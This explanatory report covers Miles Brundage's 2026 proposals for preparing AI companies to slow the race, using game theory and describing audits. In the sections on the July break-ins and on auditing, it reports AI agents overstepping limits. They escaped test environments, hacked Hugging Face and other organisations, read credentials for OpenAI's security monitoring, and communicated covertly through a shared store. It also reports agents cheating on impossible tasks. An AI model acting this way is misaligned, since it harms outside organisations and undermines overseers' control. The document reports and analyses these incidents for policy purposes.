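# Miles Brundage's 2026 proposals for slowing the AI race

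## What Miles Brundage proposed in August 2026, and why then

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, for more than six years until October 2024. He now runs a nonprofit institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. In an August 2026 opinion article for The Guardian, he proposed four things that leading AI companies could do to prepare for a slowdown in the race to build more capable systems. Two events in July prompted the article. More than a thousand employees of those companies had asked the US government for help in controlling the pace of AI, and OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

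The proposals appear in PRIME's *Нам нужны тормоза* (2026), a summary of the article that the Russian business news agency put out on 21 August. The title means "We need brakes". PRIME did not interview Brundage. Its staff condensed his text and translated parts of it into Russian, so a phrase in quotation marks there, the title included, is no proof of what he wrote in English. The available summary is also incomplete, and breaks off in the middle of the fourth proposal. In PRIME's order, Brundage wants AI companies to do the following:

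1. Voluntarily let independent auditors examine their safety and security practices, with the deep and frequent access that a nuclear safety inspector has.
2. Take an active part in the bodies where competitors already coordinate on safety, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and set up new ones.
3. Invest in technology that can prove what AI chips are doing, much as Cold War governments developed ways to check on each other's nuclear weapons.
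4. Push for laws that strengthen the incentives for safety, security and outside oversight.

A company could do all four and still train new models at full speed. Doing them would let it slow down later, together with its competitors, and show that it had done so.

### Terms

A *frontier AI company*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable AI models of its time. *Training* creates or changes a model by adjusting the numbers (parameters) that determine how it responds. *Inference* is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Both need *compute*, processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. Brundage's third proposal depends on the distinction between training and inference, because one of the tools he has in mind would prove that a set of chips is only running existing AI systems, not training new ones. An *open-weight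 model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on chips its developer does not control.

"Slowdown" can mean different things, including *pacing* and a *pause*. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast the most capable AI advances, without necessarily stopping anything. A pause completely stops a defined kind of AI development for a time. For example, it might stop the training of models above a certain size but still allow the use of existing ones. Much of the worry in the summer of 2026 was about *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. If each generation helps build the next one faster, progress could speed up a great deal, though nobody can say by how much.

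An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Companies publish many of the results in a *system card*, their own account of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. An *audit* is a wider examination, by outsiders, of a company's safety and security practices, using information that the public does not see. In an April podcast, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Brundage argued for examining the organisations that build AI instead of one model at a time. The break-ins of that summer, which happened during evaluations of hacking skill, illustrate why the difference matters. Such an evaluation measures the model's skill, but an auditor would also want to know whether the company had properly sealed the test environment.

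*Verification* means technical or physical checks that show whether a party is keeping a commitment. In his second proposal, Brundage names the *Frontier Model Forum*, an industry body through which leading AI companies share safety information.

### Brundage and his institute

Brundage describes his career in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He earned a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University, held a postdoctoral post at Oxford and worked at the US Department of Energy. At OpenAI he was first a research scientist on the policy team, then head of policy research, and finally senior adviser for "AGI readiness", a job in which he advised the company's executives and board. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

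Brundage writes that his teams drove the first several OpenAI system cards and started the company's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. PRIME also mentions the system cards, but in its Russian version they describe measures for "reducing safety". This is evidently a mistranslation of "safety mitigations", the steps a company takes to make a model less dangerous.

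When Brundage left OpenAI, he said that neither it nor any other frontier AI company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question, which he thought depended on company culture, regulation and how hard safety turned out to be. By "ready for AGI" he meant ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, so his warning did not depend on there being a single moment when machines would match people.

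He left OpenAI largely to be independent. The company's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He has since criticised OpenAI in public. In March 2025, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025), he objected to a company post about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse. The post attributed that caution to mistaken assumptions. Brundage, who had taken part in the discussions about the release, replied that the caution had been sound. He thought the post set a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would justify holding a model back.

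In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he had cofounded the year before. His *The Launch of AVERI* describes its aim as making outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. The launch coincided with *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long paper on how such audits could work. The paper has authors from more than two dozen institutions, but it states that only Brundage, as corresponding author, necessarily endorses every claim in it. He is also a non-resident senior fellow at the think tank IFP, whose profile *Miles Brundage* lists him as an adviser to the research group Epoch AI and the RAND Corporation.

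His first proposal is therefore also the cause for which his institute exists. That could count against the proposal, but AVERI does not plan to make a business of auditing. Brundage told the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn that it is a think tank and is not trying to win large companies as customers (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Some of its supporters still have a stake in auditing. By the launch it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which was to pay for 14 staff and two years of work. No single donor supplies most of the budget, but one donor is the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer that writes standards which auditors could check. According to Brundage, several current and former employees of frontier AI companies have also given money, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI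 and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free credits for using their models. Some of these are companies he wants auditors to inspect.

His interest is therefore more a campaigner's than a seller's. It extends to the fourth proposal because AVERI also works on public policies that would increase demand for audits.

Much of Brundage's August list predated the events of that summer. In his 2024 farewell post, he already wanted to find out how a company could prove that it was acting safely without revealing valuable or dangerous secrets, a problem he compared to arms control. He also called for regulation in that post, arguing that what is profitable for a company can differ from what is good for society. The events of the summer gave him an occasion to make the proposals and a much larger audience inside the industry.

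### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that AI's abilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They added that society may need a way to gain time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, for fear of falling behind. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

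PRIME reversed the meaning of this request. Its summary says the signers asked Washington to "speed up" the technology, with the verb in quotation marks as though it were theirs. The English word is "pace", which in context can only mean control over speed. PRIME's version also contradicts its own next paragraph, which reports a recommendation to slow automated AI development. The agency's rendering of the sentence about competitive pressure is close to the English, and the proposals it attributes to Brundage fit what he has published under his own name. Its summary is fairly reliable on the direction of his argument but not on his wording.

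The list of signers grew quickly. It had 1,134 signatures on the day of publication, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. That evening a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures, nearly a quarter of the total. The letter's site later showed 1,171. The total had passed 1,200 by the afternoon of 29 July, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and a few days later the programmer Simon Willison quoted 1,324.

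The signatories' seniority mattered at least as much as their number, because some of them set the pace of AI development that the letter sought a means of controlling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did his cofounders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, along with Meta's chief scientist and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies too, Stan reports, and The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* lists two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, among its supporters.

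The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause; they wanted the option to slow down later, with a third party's support. The signers agreed on the text but disagreed a good deal about what should follow. In the personal comments on the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow a deadly race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that AI companies would start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the US government got involved.

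Schulman's comment comes closest to Brundage's article. Brundage, according to PRIME, found the letter's recommendation reasonable but was struck by the signers' reason for bringing in the government, which was competitive pressure. He had experienced that pressure as an insider. His four proposals respond to anyone in the industry who concludes from it that companies can only wait.

Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had already restricted new models with few clear rules. Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Those measures governed who could use a finished model. The signers wanted tools that would apply earlier, while companies were still developing models, and that summer's security incidents had just shown why someone might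 want them.

### The break-ins

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the first incident on 21 July, a week before the letter. Several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test of hacking skill and trying to get the answers. On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had also entered four accounts on four other online services. By then it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its own researchers' access to it. It had also imposed stricter controls on its systems, accepting that they would slow its research. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing the models' behaviour.

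OpenAI had never meant to release that prototype. A government check on models about to go on sale would not have covered it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), published five days after PRIME's summary, drew on OpenAI's technical report to describe the full scale of the incident. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

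Anthropic's disclosure followed on 30 July, two days after the letter came out. OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, as far back as April. In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

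PRIME's account obscures one difference between the cases. It said that Anthropic's models had "spread" and hacked other companies, which suggests a program copying itself from machine to machine. Anthropic states that no model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. This is the company's assessment of itself, and the behaviour of the oldest of the three models raises some doubt about it. That model recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued, while the newest stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

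PRIME also described OpenAI's incident as happening "just a few days ago", although a month had passed since its disclosure. Brundage may have been counting back from the letter's date, which would make the phrase roughly right.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

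Politicians soon linked the letter to the incidents, although the signers' statement mentioned no break-in. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), published by his office, US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter and cited the hacking by OpenAI and Anthropic models as a reason for clear, mandatory rules. He said that both companies' models had escaped from secure training environments, a description that blurs the same distinction PRIME did.

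OpenAI briefly paused its own model training after the breach. Sam Altman, its chief executive and until then a leading advocate of faster AI development, said the breach had forced the pause, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself against what the new models can do.

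## Why AI companies hesitate to slow down alone

A frontier AI company has only a few months to earn back what it spent on a new model before a competitor releases a better one. Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy, described this window in June 2026, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Companies recover a significant part of the enormous cost of training while a model is both at the frontier and broadly available. After that, competition grows and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay leaves a company less time to cover its costs. Ball was objecting to government limits on who could use new models, but a company that chooses to wait loses the same weeks. It may lose more than it would under government limits, because those can hold back its competitors as well.

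*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates how much of GPT-5's development cost OpenAI recovered while it was the company's main model, from August to December 2025. In those four months, OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products and spent about $4 billion on the compute to run them, leaving a gross profit of roughly $2 billion before salaries and marketing. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. GPT-5 therefore earned back less than half of even this narrow measure of its cost before OpenAI replaced it, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. The figures are rough because they rest on press reports about OpenAI's finances and nobody can say exactly which research belongs to which model.

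On these estimates, each week of the window brought in about $330 million in revenue and $110 million in gross profit. A week's delay would have cost OpenAI less than that, because most customers would have kept paying for the older model. The loss comes from customers who leave for a better product, so it depends on how close competitors are, and a company with a long lead could wait at little cost.

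A delay also affects a company's investors and staff. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a model can lose money and still be a good investment, because demonstrating progress attracts customers and helps the company raise funds for the next model. A company that finances itself this way can't easily stop demonstrating progress, and the sums are now very large. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Staff are also paid partly in stock, of which OpenAI awarded $6 billion in 2025, so a company that falls behind risks cutting the pay of researchers its competitors would like to hire.

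Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, said in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that they continue partly because of commercial pressure, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic in September, he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their competitors abroad than about safety, Fortune (2026) reported.

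### When racing always pays

Axios called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", the standard example in game theory of two parties who each act sensibly and both end up worse off. A small example shows how this works. Two companies each decide whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented, with company A's first in each pair:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
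| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows down, company A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing down and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1, instead of the 3 each would get if both slowed down.

Trust does not help here. Even if A were certain that B would slow, A would still gain by racing. What can help is a promise with a penalty attached. Suppose that both companies promise to slow, and that a company which races anyway has a probability *d* of detection and then pays a penalty *F*. On average, cheating costs it *d* × *F* and gains it 1, so keeping the promise pays once

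*d* × *F* > 1.

Better detection makes a moderate penalty sufficient. The penalty must be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, but above 10 if they catch only a tenth, and 10 is two and a half times the most a company can win in this game. Penalties that large are hard to make believable, because a company can't pay more than it owns and a government may not want to ruin a large employer.

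### When slowing pays if the other company slows

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a company would rather race alone than slow down together with its competitor. Someone who takes the risks of AI seriously might not agree, since there is little to gain from being first to build a system that nobody can control. The payoffs could then look like this:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
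| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Each company's best choice now depends on what the other does. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will slow. Slowing gives A an average of 4*p*, and racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or when *p* is greater than two thirds.

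So a company that puts the chance at 60 percent will race, even though both companies would prefer to slow down together and neither wants to cheat. Good evidence about what the competitor is doing would be enough to change this, without any penalty.

The difficulty grows with the number of companies. Suppose A has four competitors and any one of them can spoil the slowdown by racing. If each is 90 percent likely to slow, independently of the others, the chance that all four slow is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which is just below the two thirds that A needs.

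It is hard to tell from what companies say which of the two games is closer to the truth. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes Anthropic as writing in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. A company in a stag hunt would make that offer, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to, because it gains when its competitors slow down, whether or not it means to follow them. The word "verifiably" gives the offer some value, because if others could check, an insincere company would eventually have to refuse the checks or break its word in public.

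### What the four proposals would change

Brundage's proposals act on different numbers in these games.

| Proposal | In the prisoner's dilemma | In the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Raise *d*, the chance of detecting broken safety promises | Raise *p*, the chance a company gives to its competitor slowing |
| Cooperation between companies | Raises the 3 for slowing together, if companies share safety research | Raises *p*, and the 4 for slowing together |
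| Verification technology | Raises *d* for forbidden uses of chips | Raises *p* |
| Safety laws | Set the penalty *F* and lower the 4 for racing alone | Lower the 3 for racing alone, or raise the 0 for slowing alone |

Small changes can matter a lot. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent cuts the necessary penalty from 10 to 2. In the stag hunt, if joint safety research raised the value of slowing together from 4 to 5, a company would need only a 50 percent chance that its competitor would slow. A law that raised the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 1, for example by favouring careful companies in government purchasing, would also lower the threshold to 50 percent.

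Audits and verification achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma if companies caught cheating face no penalty. That penalty could be a fine, but customers might also leave a company that an auditor had caught breaking its word, or insurers might charge it more. The proposals that companies can carry out voluntarily might be enough in a stag hunt, but they won't be enough in a prisoner's dilemma where nobody punishes cheating, which makes the fourth proposal essential in that case.

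### How a race reduces caution

Both games offer only two choices, but a real company can also keep racing and cut back a little on precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models that decision as a contest in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

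A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. The teams do not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but when *e* is 1 a team considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so that *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, or

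*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this is 1 or more, they take full precautions. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so half of these races end in disaster. With five teams, the risk rises to 80 percent. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60 percent for five. A larger *μ* also makes the race safer, because skill counts for more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

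Armstrong and his coauthors were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. When every team knows how capable all the others are, the leader can choose a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to complete safety, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. A leader with a close competitor therefore takes very few precautions. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, the average risk of disaster rises from a half to two thirds.

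In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the harmful information is about capability. The audits and verification Brundage proposes would reveal more about each company, but an auditor can report whether a company is keeping its safety commitments without revealing how good its next AI system will be. The model doesn't include such commitments, and its teams can only react to one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust would allow agreements to avoid the race to the bottom, and warn that secrecy makes those agreements harder to reach. Their result is a good reason to be careful about what auditors publish and what competitors tell each other when they meet to discuss safety.

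### When companies can cooperate

Brundage had worked on this problem years before his Guardian article. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, examined when companies would keep investing enough in safety despite competition. They assumed that a company cooperates if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

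Here *p* is again the chance that the other company cooperates, and *d* is now a payoff, not the probability of detection. The payoffs are *a* for cooperating together, *b* for cooperating alone, *c* for defecting alone and *d* for defecting together. With the numbers of the stag hunt, this gives the two-thirds threshold. With those of the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* satisfies it. From the inequality they derived five conditions that favour cooperation:

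- **High trust:** companies think it likely that others will cooperate (*p*).
- **Shared upside:** cooperating together is worth a lot (*a*).
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates and others don't (*b*).
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by defecting while others cooperate (*c*).
- **Shared downside:** everyone does badly if nobody cooperates (*d*).

Trust and payoffs affect each other. If a company has less to gain by cheating, its competitors have more reason to believe its promises. Trust can also spiral downwards, because when one company visibly loses faith in a competitor, the competitor has a reason to lose faith in return.

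Askell and colleagues recommended strategies that resemble Brundage's 2026 proposals. They wanted companies to collaborate on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight and face stronger incentives to follow safety standards. They also wanted people to correct false beliefs about AI development that make cooperation look hopeless. They asked why drug companies, which gain a lot from being first to market, have not raced to the bottom on safety, and thought the most likely explanation was that regulators, courts and customers had already made unsafe products expensive. The same reasoning supports Brundage's fourth proposal.

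Cooperation, as their paper describes it, demands less of companies than a slowdown would. Companies cooperate by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and they may compete as hard as they like on everything else. A slowdown would restrict the competition itself, so a company that slowed down alone would probably lose more than one that only paid for extra testing.

However, cooperation is usually easier than in a one-off game, because companies meet again with each new model and can punish a cheat by racing next time. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company that cheats gains 1 now. If its competitor then races in every later round, the cheat loses 2 each time, getting 1 instead of 3. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of another round is above one third, provided that the competitor notices. But if one company could gain a decisive lead in a single round,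 there might be no next time. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a one-off game. Automated AI research, the development that worries the July signers most, could produce that kind of progress, which might weaken one of the main reasons for companies to keep an agreement.

They acknowledged other limits. Real companies cooperate to different degrees, and they can dispute who has broken a vague agreement. A company can also defect by accident, and competitors could mistake a failure like the setup error behind Anthropic's break-ins for bad faith. Being first is not always an advantage either, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Where that outweighs the benefits of leading, a company has less reason to race.

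### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic once promised to slow down alone, so its record is a test of the claim that companies cannot do so. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if its models approached a new level of capability before it had adequate safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

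Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the main reason in its introduction as a "collective action problem", because the overall risk from AI depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose.

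In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that had less to do with competitors. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the strongest safeguards looked impossible for a single company. For instance, RAND researchers had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

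Danger would be hard to measure even if Anthropic had no competitors. The race therefore explains only part of the decision, although Anthropic put that part first in the policy.

Version 3.0 replaced the old promise with commitments that depended on what competitors did. If Anthropic had clear evidence that it was well ahead with a highly capable model, it would delay until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models had good safeguards, it would match those safeguards, delaying if necessary. But neither commitment applied if Anthropic was level with a less careful competitor, which is also the position in which Armstrong's leading team takes the fewest precautions.

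The requirement of strong evidence about *all* competitors is hard to meet. Anthropic had no regular way to inspect their safeguards, and a single careless company would release it from the commitment. Audits could supply some of the evidence, so Brundage's first proposal is more useful to a company with a conditional policy than to one that has promised to stop regardless. Anthropic has kept revising the policy and lists version 3.4 as in force since 8 July 2026.

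Critics saw the revised policy as a broken promise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. In his reading, the company commits itself to safety only when it is in the lead, and could change its mind about that too. In Anthropic's defence, it had warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Still, many people had understood the policy as a binding promise, and they had reason to give less weight to the next one. In the 2019 paper's terms, the revision lowered trust and gave competitors who already doubted Anthropic's restraint a better excuse for abandoning their own.

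The largest protest came in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the nonprofit specifically charged that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitments to pause alone, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the Nobel economist Oliver Hart.

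The charge about the pause commitments is accurate, but the signatories' claim that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its pledges does not fit the February revision, which the company announced and explained publicly. Signing also does not imply support for a slowdown. One signatory, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. The signatories share an objection to a company presenting itself as safer than its competitors while taking part in the same race.

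### Whether the race is an excuse

Anthropic's critics suspect that AI companies in general blame the race for choices they could make differently. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In September, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for a slower pace, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of them had named a forthcoming model that would be delayed as a result.

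There is good evidence for some of this suspicion. Companies do not always lose by going first, and some have slowed down alone. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Careful behaviour can also spread. Anthropic reports that it introduced, on its own and at reasonable cost, stricter safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to its first policy within months.

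Companies also help create the pressure they complain about through their decisions on how much money to raise, what to promise investors and how quickly to expand. Askell and colleagues warned that treating companies as though they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. Describing the race as inevitable can be self-fulfilling too, because every executive who says nobody can stop gives the others less reason to think anyone will.

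The companies reply that if a careful company stopped for a year, its customers could move to less careful ones, and the most dangerous work would continue elsewhere, perhaps in China. Semafor reported that the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. The argument is serious, but it relies on a company's belief that the world is safer with that company near the front of the race. Every competitor can believe the same about itself, and no company will slow down if they all act on that belief.

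Competition is a better reason for refusing some measures than others. The figures for GPT-5 suggest that a halt of several months could take up much of a model's useful life, so it is reasonable for a company to want its competitors to stop too. Competition is a much weaker reason to refuse an outside audit, spend nothing on verification or lobby against a law that would bind every competitor equally. A company can accept an audit, fund verification and leave such a law unopposed without losing its place in the race, and doing so would make it easier for all companies to slow down later.

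## Independent safety audits of AI companies

PRIME reports that Brundage wants AI auditors to have deep and frequent access, like nuclear safety inspectors, rather than hand out questionnaires. He also wants audits to go further than the White House's checks at the time, which measured how well AI models could hack. Taylor (2026) explains in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that a June 2026 executive order uses a classified test of hacking ability to define which models it covers. Such a test can show that a model is dangerous, but it reveals little about how securely the company stores the model or how its managers respond to a bad result.

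One purpose of an audit is to find failures that a company has missed or ignored. Another, given in PRIME's summary, is to assure each company that its competitors are following the rules. This second purpose matters more for a slowdown. A company that wants to find its own weaknesses will help an auditor look for them, but one that is breaking an agreement will try to hide it, and its competitors need to know that the auditor would have noticed. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*, from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection.

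### How an audit differs from an evaluation

In ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, an AI agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to break in by exploiting it. The test produces a score, while an auditor would examine how OpenAI ran the test and could have found two problems without seeing any scores. First, the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they fetched software from a shared internal store and found that they could leave messages for one another there, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Second, an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

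The timing of tests also matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such late testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares it to checking a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when the manufacturer learns that the chip has failed but not which step ruined it. He regrets that his own team had neither the money nor the access to work inside the companies.

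Auditors can easily make what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", in which they assess one part of a company correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. An auditor might study a well-behaved public product while a riskier model runs internally, as OpenAI's prototype did. The company might change a filter or add a tool after the audit, or combine individually safe components into an unsafe system. It might also secure its public service but protect its model's parameters poorly, so that a thief could steal them and run the model without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

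### How an audit works

The contract for an audit sets its scope, and Brundage and colleagues want that scope to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms that develop between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence. They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered all of them except those that involved no frontier AI or caused no very significant harm. The list leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

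For each risk, the auditor examines the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. The audit covers hardware because a company that cannot account for its compute may be training a model the auditor doesn't know about. Auditors also need to be able to widen the scope during the audit, since a company could otherwise keep its worst problem outside the original scope.

Auditors can have three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs, white-box access lets them examine its parameters and internal computations, and gray-box access falls in between. Auditors may also need a version without safeguards, to see what could happen if the safeguards failed. Besides the models, they need incident reports, internal risk assessments, records of decisions and interviews with staff. If a company refuses any of this without a good reason,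 Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

More access does not automatically produce better evidence, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, who can tell them which documents matter.

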